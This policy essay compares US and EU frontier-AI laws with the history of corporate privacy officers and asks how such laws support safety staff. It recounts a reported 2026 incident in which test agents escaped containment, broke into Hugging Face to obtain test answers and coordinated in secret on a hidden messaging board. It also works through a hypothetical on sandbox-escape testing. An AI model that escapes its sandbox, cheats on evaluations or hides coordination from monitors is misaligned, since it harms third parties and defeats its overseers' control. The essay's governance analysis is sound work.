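Some of SB 53's other duties are close to rules. A developer must publish a report with each new model, giving the model's release date, languages and intended uses. The largest developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers must tell the office about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

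New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Amendments in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The law takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator will be able to write detailed rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), so New York could turn a vague mandate into a checklist without another vote in the legislature. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*,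 2026).

The European Union's AI Act has covered developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers whose models pose "systemic risk" must evaluate those models, assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail, and developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, they agree to decide who in the company oversees and manages systemic risk, and to give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. None of the American laws comes as close to requiring the equivalent of a privacy office.

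Section 5 of the FTC Act applies to AI developers as it does to most businesses, so a company that exaggerates its safety testing may be illegally deceiving its customers. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation, but some states can. California's Unfair Competition Law allows penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI under the state's law on deceptive and unfair practices.

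| Duty | What the developer has to judge | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Write and follow a risk framework (SB 53) | Almost everything, under ten headings | California's attorney general |
| Publish a report with each model (SB 53) | Little, except how to summarise the risks | California's attorney general |
| Report critical safety incidents (SB 53) | Whether an incident meets the definition | California's attorney general |
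| Similar duties in New York from 2027 (RAISE Act) | Depends on rules not yet written | A new state office and the attorney general |
| Assess and reduce systemic risk (EU AI Act) | Almost everything, though the code helps | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Avoid unfair or deceptive practices (Section 5 and state laws) | Almost everything | The FTC and state attorneys general |

Congress could override the state laws. A bipartisan House draft would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. Many members of the Congress that meets in January 2027 want stricter regulation. But Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that their bills would have to survive the veto of a president whose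 administration prefers light regulation. A safety team that cites SB 53 therefore cannot be sure the law will still apply when the next model is ready.

### An incident that the specific law missed

The first serious test of these laws came in July 2026. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of unreleased models when the models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to the complaint California later filed, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved some 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face's investigation indicated that the agents were trying to find the answers to the hacking test. They gained access to five customer datasets in the process.

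OpenAI (2026) disclosed the breach on 21 July. Two weeks later its staff told a security conference that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a messaging board that employees did not know about. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that watching agents' logs closely was "101 of agent monitoring".

California said that the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deciding whether secret notes on a hidden messaging board show such a risk takes judgment, so the reporting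 duty is less precise than its 15-day deadline suggests. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the EU's law, though they doubt that the Act will cover every future incident. OpenAI did inform the EU's AI Office.

American officials turned to older and broader laws. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and said it might have violated consumer protection and other laws (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under the Unfair Competition Law and for creating a public nuisance. Bonta alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. He blames a culture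 that put "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability" (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026).

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the breach (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

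The Senate committee that considered a list of unfair practices in 1914 foresaw that such a list would miss some conduct. SB 53 was less than a year old when a dangerous incident fell outside its definitions, but the Unfair Competition Law, a general law against unfair business practices, gave the state a way to sue. This is good evidence that a vague law can reach conduct that legislators did not imagine, but much weaker evidence that such a law strengthens safety staff. The Unfair Competition Law already applied to OpenAI while its agents were leaving each other notes, yet the company did not watch them closely enough to notice.

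OpenAI changed its practices within weeks. By 18 August it had paused training for two weeks, Fortune reported, and was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to classify dangerous capabilities. California announced its formal investigation only in September. As with DoubleClick, public embarrassment seems to have worked faster than any legal proceeding, although the letter from the 15 states had already arrived and Bonta's office said it had been involved from the start.

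The financial threat is hard to estimate. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be far higher if the court counted each misled user as a separate violation. California is also seeking any profits from the alleged violations and a court order to stop them. The order may worry executives most, as the FTC's 20-year settlements did, because it would let outsiders influence how the company develops its products.

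### Where the comparison with privacy holds

Nobody has settled how dangerous a model may be before its developer has to hold it back. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists the level of detail in safety frameworks among the choices California still has to make. OpenAI began changing its safety practices after deciding that Astra, a forthcoming system, might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Executives in this position have good reason to ask the safety team what the new rules should be, just as superiors asked the early privacy officers to define a good privacy programme.

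They could also ask the team to raise a threshold that the next model is about to cross. SB 53 permits this, but the company has to publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days, so outsiders can at least see that the threshold has moved.

People who understand these risks are scarce, and many of them work for the companies. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared, one of its writers had moved to the California agency that receives incident reports, another had joined Anthropic and an adviser had joined OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who worked on AI standards for the US government, to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Someone with this background can tell a company what worries regulators, which is the role Bamberger and Mulligan attributed to privacy officers. Their contacts could also help a company shape its own regulation, as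 Edelman feared.

Outside critics have also adopted the privacy campaigners' methods. EPIC compared DoubleClick's promises with its conduct and complained to the FTC. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, in how it released a coding model. Fortune reported that OpenAI had rated the model a "high" cybersecurity risk. In September the group said OpenAI had also failed to publish promised assessments of the risk of losing control of its Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, so these complaints depend on an official taking them up, as EPIC's did. Safety researchers can still use them to warn colleagues that outsiders are comparing the company's tests with its promises.

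Safety teams therefore have open-ended duties, critics and at least one active state regulator. This is much more legal support than AI ethics staff had when researchers interviewed them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Privacy regulators could usually act after a violation and still do some good. After the Prozac email, Eli Lilly could train its staff and protect the next subscriber. With the most serious AI risks, the first violation might kill thousands of people. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, a thousandth of the law's $1 billion threshold for catastrophic financial loss, and no fine would undo the harm. A safety team also cannot point to past cases of the disaster it fears most.

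Near misses can partly take their place. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody, but it led to a lawsuit that safety staff at any developer can cite when arguing with a product team. However, near misses only warn of dangers that tend to cause minor incidents before serious ones. A company might see many minor escapes before a serious one, but have no warning before someone uses its model to make a pathogen.

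Customers' expectations, which gave privacy officers a standard to appeal to, are also less helpful to AI safety teams. People who share their location to get directions can say whether they would object to its sale, but few could say whether a one-in-10,000 chance of a major cyberattack is acceptable. The people at risk may not be customers, and the models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released. A developer's published promises can serve as a substitute standard, as they do in both SB 53 and California's lawsuit, but a company can lower this standard by promising less.

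Privacy officers shared their methods because their companies did not compete on privacy. The leading AI developers are competing to release more capable models, so an executive can answer a warning by saying that a competitor will go ahead anyway. Pusateri's remark that every major lab faces the same problem may be true, but it could also become an excuse, as other people's violations did in the experiments on ambiguous rules.

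On the other hand, a small industry is easier to supervise. The FTC could pursue only a tiny share of American companies over privacy, whereas a state attorney general can follow every frontier developer. Bonta's office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the whole AI industry's compliance with state law. Regulation that binds all competitors can also reduce the pressure to race, and a company that has just paid for new safeguards has good reason to want its rivals to buy them too. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53 a month after the breach.

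Caution tends to be more disruptive in AI than in privacy. A privacy officer can often suggest a small change, such as not recording phone locations overnight, but a safety team may have to ask the company to delay a whole model. After the breach, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). So a company will sometimes accept a major delay, at least after a public failure. It is unclear from the decision whether safety staff, lawyers or the executives' own alarm led to it.

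Safety teams have one advantage over privacy officers, which is that correcting some safety faults also improves the product. California's complaint describes models that "fail to follow instructions, cheat on tasks" and hide their misbehaviour, and customers dislike these faults too. A privacy officer who deletes useful data usually cannot claim to have improved the product. The risk for safety teams is that the company will fund work on the faults its customers notice and neglect rare dangers they never see.

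Safety staff may also lack the formal powers of a reviewing office. Many are researchers who design tests and publish results, which does not give them the authority to stop a release. SB 53 requires a company to explain how it reviews its safeguards before release, but does not specify who must do the review or whether the reviewer can withhold approval. By contrast, at one of the German companies that Bamberger and Mulligan studied, software projects received no money until the privacy staff approved them. After the breach, OpenAI introduced a comparable check by reviewing some computing jobs individually before letting them resume.

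OpenAI also created a board committee, the Safety and Security Committee, to make recommendations on critical safety decisions, and later adopted its advice to strengthen independent governance. A 2025 agreement with California bound OpenAI to have an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The committee existed throughout the months when the agents were using their messaging board, but it could not discuss something that nobody at the company had noticed, so its effectiveness depended on the company's monitoring.

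### One release decision under two laws

A hypothetical company plans to release a coding agent in ten days. Its head of safety reports that the agent escaped from its isolated environment in 3 of 1,000 test runs. Fixing this would take a month, and the company expects to lose $100 million in sales to a competitor in that time.

Under a law that requires the company to manage catastrophic risk adequately, the chief executive first has to find out whether three escapes matter. The head of safety is the best person to ask, because she can explain whether the agent found a gap by accident or was searching for one, whether the company's monitoring would catch it, and how a regulator who remembers Hugging Face would react. If she recommends a delay in a memo and the company releases the agent anyway, the memo could become evidence against the company, so anyone who wants to overrule her needs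 a good reason.

The head of product asks her what escape rate would be acceptable, and she has no number. He finds a consultant who thinks customers' security will contain the agent. The company's lawyer adds that the framework only requires the company to "consider" test results, and that the maximum penalty is $1 million, which is 1 percent of the cost of waiting. In the deterrence model, a penalty this small would not change the decision, so the decision depends on whether executives fear a larger lawsuit or a scandal. They approve a ten-page explanation of why the risk is acceptable and release the agent on time. Before the next release, the lawyer advises the safety team to put less in writing.

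A law with a fixed list of tests moves the argument about safety outside the company. Suppose one test requires an AI agent to complete 200 consecutive runs without escaping. If the agent escapes, the company cannot legally release it, and a junior employee with the test log can stop the launch as effectively as the head of safety. Nobody has to persuade the chief executive that escapes are dangerous. This is a great advantage at a company where the safety team is weak or executives do not want to listen to it.

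But the agent has a good chance of passing. If it escapes in 0.3 percent of runs, the probability that it gets through 200 independent runs without escaping is

(1 − 0.003)^200 ≈ 0.55

If the company may repeat a failed test once, the probability of passing rises to about 80 percent. In a million runs by customers, the same agent would escape about 3,000 times. A test of 1,000 runs would detect an escape about 95 percent of the time, but the regulator has to know in advance that 200 runs are too few. Once the agent has passed, the head of safety's finding of three escapes has no legal weight, and the head of product can say that the company has done everything the law requires.

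The list may also omit the danger. For example, a test that runs one agent at a time would not reveal that several agents were cooperating through a hidden messaging board. Regulators could add a test for this after an incident, but a safety researcher who suspected it beforehand would have no item on the list to cite.

A law could set minimum tests and also keep a broad duty that goes beyond them. The head of safety could then still object after the agent had passed the tests. This works only if regulators and courts refuse to treat a pass as proof that the company managed the risk adequately. In discrimination law, judges came to accept employers' grievance procedures as that kind of proof.

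### Design choices the privacy record suggests

The history of privacy most strongly supports publicising failures, which raised privacy officers' standing in both the United States and France. SB 53 makes little use of publicity. It exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services will publish only an annual summary without company names. According to The Decoder, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log all such incidents and have independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. Compulsory publication would probably get executives' attention. It could also draw spending towards the kind of incident the law defined, as breach laws drew it towards encryption, and make some companies less eager to look for incidents.

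The editing experiment and the study of diversity programmes also provide good support for a minimum set of firm rules. These rules might require AI developers to keep and check their agents' logs, isolate dangerous tests and name the person who can stop a test. None of this requires a subtle judgment about acceptable risk. The rules may help less at companies that already employ experts, but OpenAI employed many and still missed the messaging board. SB 53's reporting threshold illustrates the risk of relying on firm rules alone.

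The case for protected independence is mixed. Germany's protected privacy officers had considerable authority, but so did leading American officers without such protection. The evidence supports using legal protection to keep an advocate in the job, but it is speculative that protection would help safety staff win arguments about releases.

SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, whether they tell the attorney general or their own boss. An objection in a meeting could therefore qualify. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*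 (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An ordinary engineer who found the agents' messaging board would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

Direct access to the board is a speculative remedy. Privacy leaders who report to the chief executive have larger budgets, according to the IAPP, but company size may explain this. Under SB 53, the largest developers must let safety staff report dangers anonymously and must show these reports to directors every quarter, which is too slow for a launch ten days away. Direct access would be faster, but the team could lose its colleagues' trust, as Mulligan and Bamberger warned. It needs that trust so that engineers will mention a strange log entry before anyone knows whether it matters.

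The value of a regular forum for critics is also speculative. The FTC's workshops gave American campaigners a forum that Spanish consumer groups lacked, but the two countries differed in too many other ways for this to prove that the workshops helped. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents but gives them no place to question a developer about its framework. A state could try an inexpensive annual hearing where each developer's safety staff had to explain to outside researchers why they had changed any thresholds.
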